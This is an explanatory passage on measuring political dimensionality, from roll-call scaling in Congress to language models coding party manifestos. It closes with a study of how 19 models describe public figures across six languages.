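| Actors | Each economic item | Each cultural item |
|---|---|---|
| 3 on the right | +1 | +1 |
| 3 on the left | −1 | −1 |
| 1 mixed | +1 | −1 |
| 1 mixed | −1 | +1 |

The economic items correlate perfectly with one another, and so do the cultural items. Six actors give the same answer to the economic items as to the cultural items and two give opposite answers, so the correlation between an economic item and a cultural item is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. Each of the six items contributes one unit of variance. The first component, which adds all six answers, accounts for 3 × (1 + 0.5) = 4.5 units, or 75%. The second, which subtracts the cultural answers from the economic ones, accounts for 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5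 units, or 25%.

If we remove the two mixed actors, each remaining actor gives the same answer to all six items. The correlation rises to 1, and one component explains 100% of the variance, even though the questions still cover two subjects and nobody has changed an answer. The number of components therefore depends on both the questions and the respondents.

In the example, the first component is the sum of the economic and cultural axes and the second is their difference, so a researcher who labelled the second component "cultural" would be mistaken. The percentages also depend on the coding. If the cultural answers were coded ±2 and not standardised, the first component's share would rise from 75% to 86%. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (Meisels, Huang and Tang, 2026) gives this sensitivity to rescaling as one reason not to combine different measures of ideology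 with PCA.

### Word counts in place of votes

The same idea works for text. Jonathan Slapin and Sven-Oliver Proksch's Wordfish (2008) treats each word somewhat like a bill. In the model, how often an author uses a word depends on the length of the text, how common the word is, and the author's position multiplied by the word's political slant. *Text-Based Ideal Points* (Vafa, Naidu and Blei, 2020) extends this approach to texts on many topics. In its analysis of Senate speeches about guns, "constitutional rights" marks the conservative end and "background checks" the liberal end, while "gun" is neutral. The method used neither votes nor party labels, yet it largely separated the parties and came close to the positions estimated from votes.

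Unlike manifesto coding, Wordfish needs no categories. Its weakness is that authors' word choices also differ for reasons unrelated to ideology. Vafa and colleagues describe it as a model for texts on a single issue, though it has been popular for analyzing manifestos. Both methods give each author one number, so neither can show whether a second axis is needed.

### How analysts choose the number of dimensions

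Most analysts fit one axis, then two, then three, and stop when another axis adds little. They disagree about how to measure what an axis adds.

Explained variance is the simplest measure. Under one rule, the analyst keeps every component that explains more variance than a single item would. In the eight-actor example, that means more than one unit, so both components pass. In the "elbow" test, the analyst plots the components in order of size and looks for the point where the curve flattens. Parallel analysis compares the components with those from random data, which is useful because noise can also produce large percentages. When Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the ratings in their Community Notes data to destroy any real pattern, two axes still split the variance 50/50. In the real data, three axes split it almost evenly (36%, 33% and 31%), but the third barely helped to predict unseen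 ratings.

A second measure is the share of votes that the model classifies correctly. This share is high for any lopsided vote, since guessing that everyone sides with the majority gets 90% of a 90–10 vote right. Analysts of Congress therefore use the aggregate proportional reduction in error (APRE):

APRE = (minority votes − classification errors) / minority votes

Both quantities are totals over all roll calls. The score is 0 if the model does no better than guessing the majority side, and 1 if it makes no errors.

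In the eight-actor example, a single line can classify 45 of the 48 answers correctly, or 94%. The two mixed actors go between the left and right groups, with the economically right-wing one further to the right. All the economic answers then fit, and each cultural item has one error. Every item splits 4–4, so there are 24 minority votes and the APRE is 21/24, or 0.875. On the same data, one axis therefore explains 75% of the variance, classifies 94% of the answers correctly and has an APRE of 0.875, although a quarter of the actors contradict it completely on one of the two subjects. Comparing studies therefore requires checking which of these figures each one reports.

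Held-out prediction, the strictest of the common tests, checks whether an extra axis helps to predict votes left out of the fit. Andreou and Sirivianos held out whole topics as well as individual ratings. They estimated raters' positions without any notes on COVID or Ukraine. They then kept those positions fixed, used half of each topic's ratings to estimate the notes' positions, and predicted ratings on that topic. The second axis cut the prediction error on COVID notes from 0.335 to 0.271. A dimension that predicts ratings on topics it was not estimated from is unlikely to be just a label for one topic.

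One axis may fit badly because opinions are multidimensional or because they lack "constraint", which is how well a person's opinions on some issues predict their opinions on others. *The Structure of Political Choices* (Marble and Tyler, 2021) distinguishes the two. Someone who answers at random has no constraint, so adding axes would not help predict their next answer. A language model whose answers change with the wording of a question could look multidimensional only because it lacks constraint.

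None of these tests settles the number of dimensions. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014) point out in *Polarization and Ideology* that a model with enough dimensions fits any set of votes perfectly. Formal tests exist in principle but are hard to compute for roll calls, and the criteria that penalise complexity do so by a somewhat arbitrary amount. So the analyst has to decide how much of the voting record to treat as noise.

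### What the tests find for Congress

Poole and Rosenthal concluded that congressional voting over the whole of US history has "one-and-a-half" dimensions. The first is left-right. The second mattered most in the middle of the twentieth century, when race and civil rights split the Democrats. Many Southern Democrats supported their party on economic questions but opposed civil rights laws, and a single economic dimension cannot represent both positions.

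The Senate of 1967–68 still had a visible second dimension. Poole and colleagues classify 80.5% of its votes correctly with one axis and 84.3% with two. Guessing the majority side would get about 70% right, so the APRE, which measures improvement over that baseline, is a better guide. It rises from 0.35 to 0.48 with the second axis. The components also shrink sharply after the second.

The scores themselves are a warning against naming an axis too quickly. Poole and colleagues print the positions of nine senators:

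| Senators | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Four Southern Democrats (Alabama, Arkansas) | 0.04 to 0.63 | 0.57 to 0.85 |
| Two Alaska Democrats | −0.72 and −0.44 | 0.50 and 0.70 |
| One Arizona Democrat | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Two Republicans (Arizona, California) | −0.08 and 0.83 | −0.57 and −0.24 |

The Southerners and the Alaskans are level on the second axis and separated on the first. If the second axis were simply civil rights, the two groups should be far apart on it. Among these nine senators, it mainly separates Democrats from Republicans. Nine senators are too few to settle what the axis means, but the region and party divisions clearly need two dimensions, and they need not line up with the axes.

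In recent decades one axis has been enough to summarise congressional voting. Clinton and colleagues report that one axis correctly classified 89.9% of 444,326 individual votes in the House of 1999–2000. Of the 1,073 roll calls, 66 did not divide members along this axis, and only two of those were closer than 60–40. Aldrich and colleagues calculated the aggregate proportional reduction in error (APRE) for every Senate from 1945 to 2010 and found that the gain from a second axis shrank to almost nothing over the period. Civil rights and abortion, which once cut across the main axis, now divide members along it.

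### When parties hide the other dimensions

Aldrich and colleagues show that the voting record cannot establish that American legislators' opinions have become one-dimensional. They simulated 3,600 legislatures with 101 members each, in which the true number of dimensions ranged from 1 to 20. Each member belonged to one of two parties, which differed on up to four of the dimensions. Members voted on randomly generated bills according to their own preferences, and the researchers scaled the votes with W-NOMINATE.

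When the parties did not differ, the results resembled those of the real Senate only if the true number of dimensions was about one to three. When the parties were far apart, one dimension appeared to be enough whether the true number was one, seven or fifteen. A gap of three standard deviations between the parties on each divided issue was enough to produce figures like the real Senate's. The Senate of 1959–60, perhaps the least polarised since the war, had a gap of about three or four standard deviations.

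Differences between the parties can produce one large component even when knowing a Democrat's opinion on one issue doesn't help predict the same Democrat's opinion on another. Suppose legislators hold opinions on 15 issues that are unrelated within each party, with a variance of 1 each, and the parties are four standard deviations apart on each of four issues. Those four gaps combine along the line from one party's average to the other's, so the variance is 17 along that line and 1 along each of the other 14 directions. The first component therefore accounts for 55% of the variance, and each of the others accounts for about 3%.

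The simulated legislators were under no pressure from party leaders, and such pressure would strengthen the effect. Clinton and colleagues note that when leaders persuade members to vote against their preferences, the estimated positions look more polarised than the true ones. Aldrich and colleagues cite Frances Lee's finding that votes with no apparent ideological content, such as those that distribute public money, also lie along the main axis when they divide the parties. A member's position can also change with their role. After Jeffords's switch made Tom Daschle majority leader, Daschle went from about the 10th most liberal senator to about the 41st.

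One remedy is to scale each party separately. In the simulations, this gave close to the true number of dimensions however far apart the parties were. When Aldrich and colleagues did the same for the real Senate, they found no trend towards fewer dimensions since 1945 and, if anything, a slight trend towards more. This suggests that the parties have moved apart without the issues becoming less varied.

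The evidence has limits. Scaling parties separately discards the votes on which a party is united. The simulations assume that votes which split a party come up at random, but leaders may keep such votes off the agenda. The simulated and real records are compared by eye rather than with a formal test. And a single axis still predicts most votes in Congress, so it remains a good summary of behaviour, which is what many researchers want.

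A single axis can also misplace individuals. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, note that NOMINATE ranked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as more conservative than 69% of Democrats in the House of 2019–20. She and other members of the progressive "Squad" sometimes vote against their party because a bill does not go far enough, as all six did on the infrastructure bill of November 2021. NOMINATE records only that they voted with Republicans. The paper's model can treat a small number of votes as exceptions, which places Ocasio-Cortez back on the left of the party. Another analyst might explain the same votes with a second axis that measures loyalty to the party leadership. A language model that rejected a bill as too timid would pose the same problem, because its vote alone would not show why it rejected the bill.

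Findings about Congress may not apply to other legislatures. Andreou and Sirivianos cite Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland (2006) for the conclusion that the number of dimensions varies by legislature and period. Aldrich and colleagues note that the one-dimensional pattern disappeared in the Confederate Congress, which had no strong parties, and that studies of state legislatures without strong two-party systems report something similar. A second dimension that adds nothing in Congress could therefore still matter in a multiparty parliament.

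### Two hazards with language models

The first hazard is that language models tend to give similar answers. If ten models answer 30 questions and all agree on 28, those 28 have no variance and cannot affect the components. The result then depends on a few dissenting answers to the other two questions. Suppose two models dissent on each question. If the same two dissent on both, the questions correlate perfectly and one component explains all the variance. If only one model dissents on both, the correlation falls to 0.375 and the first component's share to 69%. If the dissenters are four different models, the correlation is −0.25, and the largest component contrasts the two questions instead of combining them. A different wording could easily change a handful of answers, which would change both the number of dimensions and their meaning.

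Congress has a milder version of this problem. Meisels and colleagues report that different measures of politicians' positions, such as votes, donations and campaign platforms, agree very well across both parties but only weakly within one. This is partly because positions vary less within a party, so noise makes up more of the variation in each measure. If two measures each contain independent noise with a variance of 1, and the true positions have a variance of 9, the measures correlate at 9/10. If the true variance is 1, they correlate at 1/2, and if it is 0.25, at 1/5. Language models that are all moderately left of centre resemble members of one party more than a whole legislature.

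This problem is worse when there are few voters or votes. A model with d dimensions, n voters and m votes has nd + m(d + 1) unknowns. The Senate of 1997–98, with 100 members and 534 roll calls, provides about 46 recorded votes per unknown in one dimension and 30 in two. The Supreme Court, with nine justices and 213 decisions, provides about four and three. A study of a dozen language models is closer to the court than to the Senate. Adding near-identical versions of the same model does not solve the problem, because they supply little new information and give that model's answers extra weight.

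Researchers can avoid unstable components by using a human reference space. They estimate each bill's discrimination and difficulty from the human votes, hold these values fixed, and find the position that makes the language model's votes most likely. The axes are then as stable as the human data allow. But models placed in such a space can differ only along its axes.

Suppose a researcher estimates the space from the six consistent actors in the eight-actor example, which gives a single axis, and then projects onto it a language model that is left on the three economic items and right on the three cultural ones. The model's answers cancel out and it lands in the exact centre, like a model that tosses a coin for each answer. A third model that never takes a side would also land there if the researcher scored neutral answers as zero. Congress since the 1990s is close to one-dimensional, so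 a model's single score in that space reveals little about whether its economic and cultural answers agree.

The limit remains when researchers scale models together with legislators, as Aldahoul and colleagues did, because the legislators far outnumber the models and largely determine the axes. It also applies to a regression that converts models' votes into CHES scores, since the result can have only the axes on which the experts scored the parties. It helps to report how well a model's projected position predicts its own votes. For the economically left, culturally right model, the position would correctly predict only three of the six answers, which suggests that its place in the centre does not describe its politics.

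## Language models as coders of party texts

Researchers who let a language model answer in free text then have to code its answers. Trained coders are too slow and expensive for thousands of answers, so researchers usually use a second model, whose errors then affect the results. If the second model scores everything slightly too far left, every chatbot it codes will look slightly more left-wing than it is. Most of the evidence on how well models code political text comes from manifestos and politicians' speeches, because human experts have already scored those.

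### Asking and averaging

In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2024) prompt a model to place one sentence or tweet at a time on a named scale, such as 0 for extremely left to 100 for extremely right. The model returns "NA" if the text has no political content. A manifesto's position is the average of its sentences' numeric scores, so five sentences scored 20, 35, NA, 65 and NA give (20 + 35 + 65)/3, or 40.

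Irrelevant sentences do not count, so extra pages on farming do not pull the score towards zero as they would with RILE. The scores also reflect how strong each statement is, which a count of categories misses. But mild sentences on the subject still count, so a manifesto with ten radical sentences and ninety mild ones looks moderate.

The prompt does not define "left" or "right", so the axis gets its meaning from the model's training rather than from a published list. Adding a description of the axis to the prompt made little difference for the manifestos.

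Le Mens and Gallego tested language models' scores against four benchmarks. They compared scores for 900 tweets by members of Congress, posted after GPT-4's training data ended, with ratings from 597 online participants. They also averaged the scores of 100 tweets for each of 98 senators and compared the results with positions estimated from roll-call votes. They compared scores for 18 British manifestos with economic and social positions from political scientists who had coded every sentence, and scores for 36 speeches in the European Parliament, in ten languages, with ratings by crowd workers. The best models' correlations with these benchmarks exceeded 0.90, and classifiers trained on about a million congressional tweets did worse. Scoring the 900 tweets cost $1.50 with GPT-4 and £1,626 with human raters.

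In *JEV versus LLMs* (October 2026), Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated the last two tests with newer models, including JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text.

| Correlation with human coding | Manifestos, economic | Manifestos, social | Speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (original study) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.977 | 0.952 | 0.947 |
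| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.974 | 0.940 | 0.905 |
| JEV | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Newer models have improved very little on the manifestos because earlier models left almost no room for improvement. The manifestos are also a fairly easy test, since all 18 come from Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats. However, Le Mens and Gallego found that the best models also tracked changes within each party.

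A more serious worry is that models already know where parties stand. Denney and DiGiuseppe gave models pairs of European party names, without any text, and asked which party was more right-wing. The resulting scales correlated with expert placements at an average of 0.88 for JEV, 0.84 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.76 for Qwen. A high correlation on manifestos that name their party therefore does not prove that the scores came from the text. A chatbot's answer carries no party name, so a model scoring it may do less well than these figures suggest.

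### Ensembles and six issues

*Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025) scores whole documents instead of sentences. A model first writes a 300- to 400-word English summary of a manifesto's content on one issue. A model then places the summary on a seven-point scale with a written description of each point, or returns "NA". GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote a summary and scored all three, which gave nine scores. The researchers repeated the scoring with three worked examples in the prompt and averaged all 18 scores.

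They did this for 235 manifestos in 21 languages. They also randomly split the experts in an existing survey into two halves and correlated the halves' answers, to see how high a correlation with experts could reasonably be.

| Issue | Models and experts | Two halves of the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and public services | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Social lifestyle | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Immigration | 0.89 | 0.88 |
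| European Union | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Environment | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Decentralisation | 0.49 | 0.78 |

On five of the six issues, the models agree with the experts about as closely as the experts agree with one another. The models' success on immigration is notable because the Manifesto Project has had separate codes for it only since 2014. An ensemble of three open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, gave nearly the same positions on every issue except decentralisation.

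Benoit and colleagues also scored 23 coalition agreements. A coalition's policy should normally fall between the positions of its member parties, and it did so in 64% of cases with the models' scores but only 38% with scores from hand-coded sentences. In a 2026 summary of the article, they claim that models locate positions better than experts do. The correlations cannot show this because they are measured against the experts' scores, and the coalition test compares the models with hand coding of sentences, not with expert surveys.

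To check whether the models were relying on what they knew about the parties, the researchers deleted party names from the summaries and had GPT-4o score them again. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99. This rules out help from party names during scoring, but the models that wrote the summaries had the full manifestos, including the names.

### Right order, wrong level

A correlation does not depend on where a scale's zero or midpoint is. Suppose experts place three parties at 30, 50 and 70 on a left-right scale from 0 to 100, and a coder places them at 20, 40 and 60. The correlation is 1, but the coder has placed the centrist party left of centre.

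Corti and Siraj (2026), in *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, found a shift of this kind. They applied ask-and-average to manifestos from the 2024 European Parliament election, with three models scoring each sentence from 0 to 5 on environmental protection and on climate change. For the 25 parties they could compare with the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, the models largely reproduced the experts' ordering but placed the parties systematically greener. Corti and Siraj attribute the gap to the difference between what parties promise and what they do in office. Benoit and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results on the environment and decentralisation. Almost no manifesto opposes decentralisation, and the Manifesto Project's human coding confirms this.

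The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the gap ranged from 0.48 to 0.87 points across the three models, which all scored identical sentences. The choice of coder can therefore shift the average party's score by about 0.4 points, or 8% of the scale. The scale also assigns 0 to both neutral and hostile sentences, so it has no neutral midpoint and it is unclear which score should count as the centre.

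In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) tested separately whether models can compare parties' emphasis on an issue and whether they can judge the level of one party's emphasis. They asked seven models about four parties in Japan and four in South Korea, using the Manifesto Project's percentages as the answer key. When asked which of a country's four parties emphasized an issue most, the models were right 58.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% for always naming the best single party. When asked to rate one party's emphasis on a four-level scale, they were right only 22.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% for always answering "not a stated priority".

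Most of the errors overstated an issue's priority. The models rated an issue a moderate or core priority in 72% of cases, when the true figure was 34%. Because the overstatement was fairly consistent, rankings built from these inflated levels still identified the correct party about as often as direct comparisons did.

This study is only indirect evidence about models as coders. Its models answered from memory, without a text, and the questions were about emphasis. Benoit and Laver (2026), in *Measuring issue salience for political parties using LLMs*, describe emphasis as substantially harder to score than position. But Corti and Siraj's models, which did have the text, also got the order mostly right and the level wrong.

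In studies of chatbots, "model A is to the left of model B" is therefore a safer claim than "model A is left of centre", because the first depends only on the order being right, while the second depends on the midpoint. Researchers can reduce the problem by having the same coder score party manifestos as well and reporting which parties a chatbot falls between. A constant error then cancels out if the coder makes the same error on a chatbot's prose as on a manifesto.

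### Following the codebook

Some researchers want categories instead of scores, so they ask a model to label text using the Manifesto Project's codebook. This works less well, at least with the models tested so far. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) gave two small open-weight models the full codebook, with 142 labels. Neither model had an F1 score above 0.21, on a scale where 1 means every label is right and both missed and false labels lower the score. The researchers examined 62 of one model's outputs by hand, and 45% broke the instructions, for instance by giving several labels or inventing one. One output labeled a sentence on education funding as welfare, although the codebook explicitly excludes education from that category.

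As with human coders, only some of these mistakes would change a RILE score. Confusing "democracy" with "freedom and human rights" would change it, but confusing welfare with education would not.

Larger models do better at coding party texts. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.44 on 49 Manifesto categories when given only the label names. It scored 0.49 when also given the written definitions, and 0.61 when given eight similar sentences coded by humans but no definitions.

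The definitions help so little partly because models rely on the ordinary meaning of a label's name. Mishra and colleagues attached each definition to a different label, so that a model following the codebook would have to change its answers. Mistral-7B, a small model, followed the new definitions for 3% of the Manifesto sentences and gave the original label for 30%. The remaining answers matched neither or were not valid labels. Fine-tuning on human-coded sentences increased agreement with the original labels by about 8 percentage points but did not make the model follow the definitions more often.

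Swapping definitions is an extreme test, and a model that ignores an absurd definition might still follow a sensible refinement. The researchers also tested only open-weight models well behind today's best. Still, high agreement with past coding does not show that a model is applying the written rules. If a researcher redefines a category, for example to include immigration in a cultural scale, the model may keep using the old meaning.

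### Texts that models predict badly

A coder could also be less accurate for some parties than for others. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) measured how well ten models predict party texts. Their main measure, perplexity, is high when a model assigns low probability to the words that come next. For manifestos, they used a related measure that adjusts for text length. They ranked five party families in each of ten languages, giving 4 points to the best-predicted family and 0 to the worst. Equal treatment would give every family an average of 2.

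| Party family | Average points, range across models |
|---|---|
| Socialist and other left | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| Social democratic | 3.0 to 3.3 |
| Liberal | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Conservative | 2.4 to 3.1 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4 to 0.8 |

The models predict nationalist texts worst, but they predict conservative texts better than liberal or socialist-left ones, so prediction does not worsen steadily from left to right. In the European Parliament, speeches from the main centre-left and centre-right groups had the lowest perplexity, lower than those from the Greens and the liberals, so mainstream style may matter as much as ideology. Base models and their instruction-tuned versions gave almost the same rankings, which suggests that the differences arise in pretraining.

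Lerner and Yvon found that texts with higher perplexity tend to get worse translations, which could affect Benoit and colleagues' method, in which models summarise foreign-language manifestos in English. They did not test whether models code nationalist texts less accurately. If nationalist texts produce more random coding errors, their scores will tend to shrink towards the centre, compressing the TAN end of the cultural axis, where many of the parties that do not fit a single left-right line are found.

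### Asking for one axis at a time

A language model asked to place a text between left and right returns one number, whatever the text contains. A pacifist who favours free markets and a religious supporter of the welfare state might both score about 50, just as they both score 0 on RILE. Asking separately for economic and social positions, as Le Mens and Gallego do for manifestos, lets a text's two scores differ. But the researcher still chooses the number of axes, and scores on two axes cannot show whether a third is needed.

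Asking a model about each issue separately also does not guarantee that its answers will be independent. Benoit and colleagues found that when a manifesto did not mention an issue, Claude and Gemini usually reported only that, while GPT-4o tended to add what the party's overall ideology suggested. As a result, 9% of the scores based on GPT-4o's summaries were missing, compared with 21% for Claude's. Filling gaps this way assumes that a party's position on one issue follows from its positions on others, which is what a study of dimensions is meant to test.

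Even a small amount of such inference can make two independent axes look like one. Suppose parties' economic and cultural positions are unrelated and equally spread out, and a coder adds half of each party's cultural position to its economic score and half of its economic position to its cultural score. Each score then correlates with the true position at 0.89, about as well as Benoit and colleagues' scores match the experts. But the two scores correlate with each other at 0.80, and in a principal component analysis a single component would account for 90% of the variance.

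Researchers can check for this when they have expert scores on both axes. They subtract the experts' economic scores from the coder's, then test whether the differences correlate with the parties' cultural positions. In the invented example the correlation would be perfect, even though each axis had passed its own validation.

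## Nineteen models describing political figures, coded with Manifesto Project categories

A language model's answers can suggest a political leaning even if nobody asks it a political question. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe politicians, activists and other public figures, and measured how favourable each description was. They then grouped the figures using categories adapted from the Manifesto Project. If a model describes environmentalists more favourably than other models do, and nationalists less favourably, it probably has a political leaning.

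They chose this indirect approach because answers to direct political questions change with the wording, and because few people give a chatbot a questionnaire in ordinary use. They also suspected that models from different parts of the world would differ in ways a Western left-right scale would miss, so they wanted to derive the axes from the data.

### From a name to a point on a map

The names came from Pantheon, a database of about 89,000 notable people drawn from Wikipedia. Buyl and colleagues kept people who were born after 1850, were still alive after 1920 and had a Wikipedia summary in all six official UN languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). They included every remaining activist, political scientist and diplomat, and applied a popularity threshold to everyone else, setting it higher for less political occupations. Of the 3,991 people left, just over half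 were politicians or soldiers, but 1,087 came from the least political group of occupations, and the list includes the footballer Romelu Lukaku.

In November and December 2024, the researchers asked every model to describe every political figure, in whichever of the six languages the model officially supported. They treat each pairing of a model and a language as a separate respondent, which gives 77 respondents. Claude in English and Claude in Arabic, for example, count as two.

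The researchers use Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about American surveillance in 2013, as an example. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the English prompt "Tell me about Edward Snowden". The model described his career, the leaks and his asylum in Russia, and noted that some people consider him a hero and others a traitor. In a new conversation, the researchers told the same model that "someone" had written this text and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". The model chose "neutral", which counts as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

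To connect people such as Snowden to political ideas, Buyl and colleagues next reworded the Manifesto Project categories, which describe what parties write, so that they could apply to a person. They added tags for supporting and opposing China and Russia, and separated people who fight corruption from people involved in it. They then used GPT-4 to label each of the resulting 61 tags yes or no for each person, based on the person's English Wikipedia summary. Snowden got eight tags, six for supporting internationalism, democracy, human rights, civic-mindedness, Russia and certain demographic groups, and two for opposing the United States and the "national way of life".

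Snowden's 0.5 is therefore included in eight of the 61 tag averages for Claude in English, but it has little effect on each. If 400 people have a tag, raising one person's rating by a step changes the average by 0.0006.

Some respondents rate almost everyone favourably, and some tags get favourable ratings from almost every respondent, so the researchers subtract both tendencies. Suppose Claude in English averages 0.62 for critics of the United States and 0.66 across all tags, while all respondents average 0.60 for those critics and 0.67 across all tags. The adjusted score is 0.62 − 0.66 − 0.60 + 0.67 = 0.03, so Claude would be slightly warmer towards critics of the United States than expected from its own average and the tag's average. PCA then gives each tag a weight on each component. Multiplying each of Claude's 61 adjusted scores by its tag's weight on one component and adding the results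 gives Claude's horizontal position on the map. The weights on a second component give its vertical position in the same way.

### A second axis about China

The first component explains 54.7% of the variance, and Buyl and colleagues interpret it as running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. The second explains 11.3% and runs from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world order. Jais and Silma, two models built for Arabic speakers, are at the conservative-nationalist extreme. Google's Gemini is far to the progressive side on the first component and towards the China-critical end of the second. Teuken, a German-made model designed to reflect European values, is also on the progressive side when prompted in French or Spanish, but at the multipolar end of the second component.

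The first component resembles the cultural axis of European politics. The second places supporters of free markets opposite critics of China, who may be socialists or libertarians, so it does not correspond to the economic axis. A model's vertical position on the map therefore reveals little about whether it favours higher taxes. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) instead places models and parties on the economic and GAL-TAN axes of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey.

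The geopolitical axis depends on which models, political figures and tags the researchers included. They combined American, Chinese, Russian and Arab models, asked about heads of state and dissidents from around the world, and added tags for attitudes to China and Russia. A study of only American models and American politicians would contain much less disagreement about China for a component to capture. The models could also differ along an economic axis that is too small to appear in the first two components.

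The percentages are also hard to compare with those from questionnaires, because the 61 averages come from overlapping groups of people. If two tags cover 100 people each and share 50 of them, their averages would correlate at 0.5 before any centring, even if every rating were random, because half the ratings behind them are the same. That overlap appears in PCA as a common dimension. Averaging hundreds of ratings also removes much of the noise found in single answers, which increases the share of variance a few components can explain.

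Buyl and colleagues call the map exploratory and do not test how many components it needs. The first two components leave 34% of the variance unexplained. No party or politician rated anyone, so the map has no human reference space. Its centre is the average of the respondents, so a model on the progressive side is more progressive than that average but not necessarily left of centre by any country's standards.

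### Separating language from model

Both components mix differences between models with differences between languages. On the horizontal axis, respondents prompted in English, French and Spanish tend to be on the progressive side, and those prompted in the other three languages on the conservative side. If all 19 models gave identical answers within each language, the map would still have six distinct points, and PCA could produce up to five components, none of which would describe a difference between models.

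Models that support more languages also have more weight in the analysis. Claude contributes six points to the map, while the Russian model YandexGPT contributes only two, for Russian and English. If the multilingual models' answers differ greatly between languages, those differences can shape the axes on which all the other models are placed. Running PCA on the English answers alone would avoid this, and other researchers could do so because Buyl and colleagues have released their data.

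Other work confirms that the same model's answers can depend on the language of the prompt. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) reports that commercial models answered the same questions about China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English, and connects this to state-controlled media in the training data. Bladon (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, instead traces geopolitical bias to post-training, the stage at which developers shape a model's answers, and finds that the language of the prompt amplifies it. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they train their models.

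The study's most dramatic comparison is between Chinese companies' models prompted in Chinese and American companies' models prompted in English. The people the American models rated much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Those the Chinese models favoured were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison is close to what users in the two countries would see, but because both the models and the language differ, it cannot show how much of the gap would remain if all the models were prompted in English.

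Averaged over languages, only some of the regional differences are ideological. Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with peace, equality, human rights and minority groups. Models from Arab countries were relatively unfavourable to people in all four categories and relatively favourable to people involved in corruption. Russian models were more favourable than average to both supporters and critics of the United States, which is hard to interpret as a political position. These results are relative to the other regions, so "unfavourable" can still mean a positive description.

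Comparisons are cleaner between models from the same country prompted in the same language. Among American models prompted in English, Gemini was more favourable than the rest to people associated with inclusion, equity and sustainability. xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. Among Chinese models prompted in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen favoured people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan favoured those associated with economic strategy and central planning. These two also differed on whether they favoured supporters of the United States and Europe or supporters of China and Russia.

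In a news report on the study, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, Dolan (2026) describes Grok as showing "tendencies toward conservative nationalism". The comparison supports only the weaker claim that Grok was closer to conservative nationalism than other American models were in late 2024. All the models are now two years old. Tijl De Bie, a co-author of the study, told Dolan that the effects may be small in isolation but could matter because so many people use these models.

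### What the ratings can and cannot measure

A favourable description of a person does not necessarily endorse that person's policies. Every respondent rated Nicholas Winton, who helped rescue Jewish children from the Nazis, "very positive", which is presumably not evidence of their positions on economics or immigration. A model might similarly praise a dissident's courage without endorsing the dissident's programme. Buyl and colleagues called the ratings "moral assessments" in an earlier version of the paper, but used the weaker term "sentiment" in the published version.

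A person's rating also cannot be attributed to any one of their tags. If a model describes Snowden favorably because he defended privacy, its average for people tagged as supporters of Russia rises too. Averaging over many people reduces this problem only if their tags occur in many different combinations. Most people tagged as supporters of China may well be Chinese, so a model that describes Chinese public figures favorably in general would look ideologically pro-Chinese. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that a person's region of origin could distort the results in this way.

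One model assigned the tags by making yes-or-no decisions about English summaries. The researchers spot-checked the tags but did not systematically compare them with human coding, and they accept that English Wikipedia may bring a Western view of who is corrupt or who stands for peace. They argue that tagging errors do not weaken the statistical significance of their comparisons, because every model is compared on the same people with the same tags. This is too generous, because errors can shrink the measured differences. If one in five people under a tag do not belong there and models do not disagree about them, a true gap of 0.10 between two models shrinks to 0.08. Random errors can therefore hide a difference, though they are unlikely to create one, as the researchers conceded in the earlier version of the paper.

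A bigger weakness is that each model rated its own text. If two models wrote the same balanced paragraph about Snowden, but one rated it "neutral" and the other "very positive", the study would place them differently, even though a user who read only the paragraphs would notice no difference. Teuken often answered "very negative", which may reflect how it uses the scale more than how it writes. Subtracting each respondent's average corrects for uniform harshness, but not for harshness that depends on who is being described.

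Buyl and colleagues considered using a single judge, which would have brought its own ideology into every rating, and having every model judge every text, which would have been very expensive and hard to analyse. A middle option was to have a panel of three models, like the one Corti and Siraj used for manifestos, rate a few thousand of the descriptions. This would have shown how much of the map comes from the models' writing and how much from their judging.

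The researchers checked the answers more thoroughly. They used GPT-4o to compare each description with the person's Wikipedia summary in the language of the prompt, and discarded 14.26% of responses because the description did not match or the model had refused. In one mismatch, Baichuan, a Chinese model, had apparently confused someone called Dmitry Pavlov with the physiologist known for his experiments on dogs. They dropped another 0.36% because the rating was unusable. They also discarded a name in a given language if fewer than half the models had given a valid response. This left 257,417 of the 307,307 responses, covering 3,978 people.

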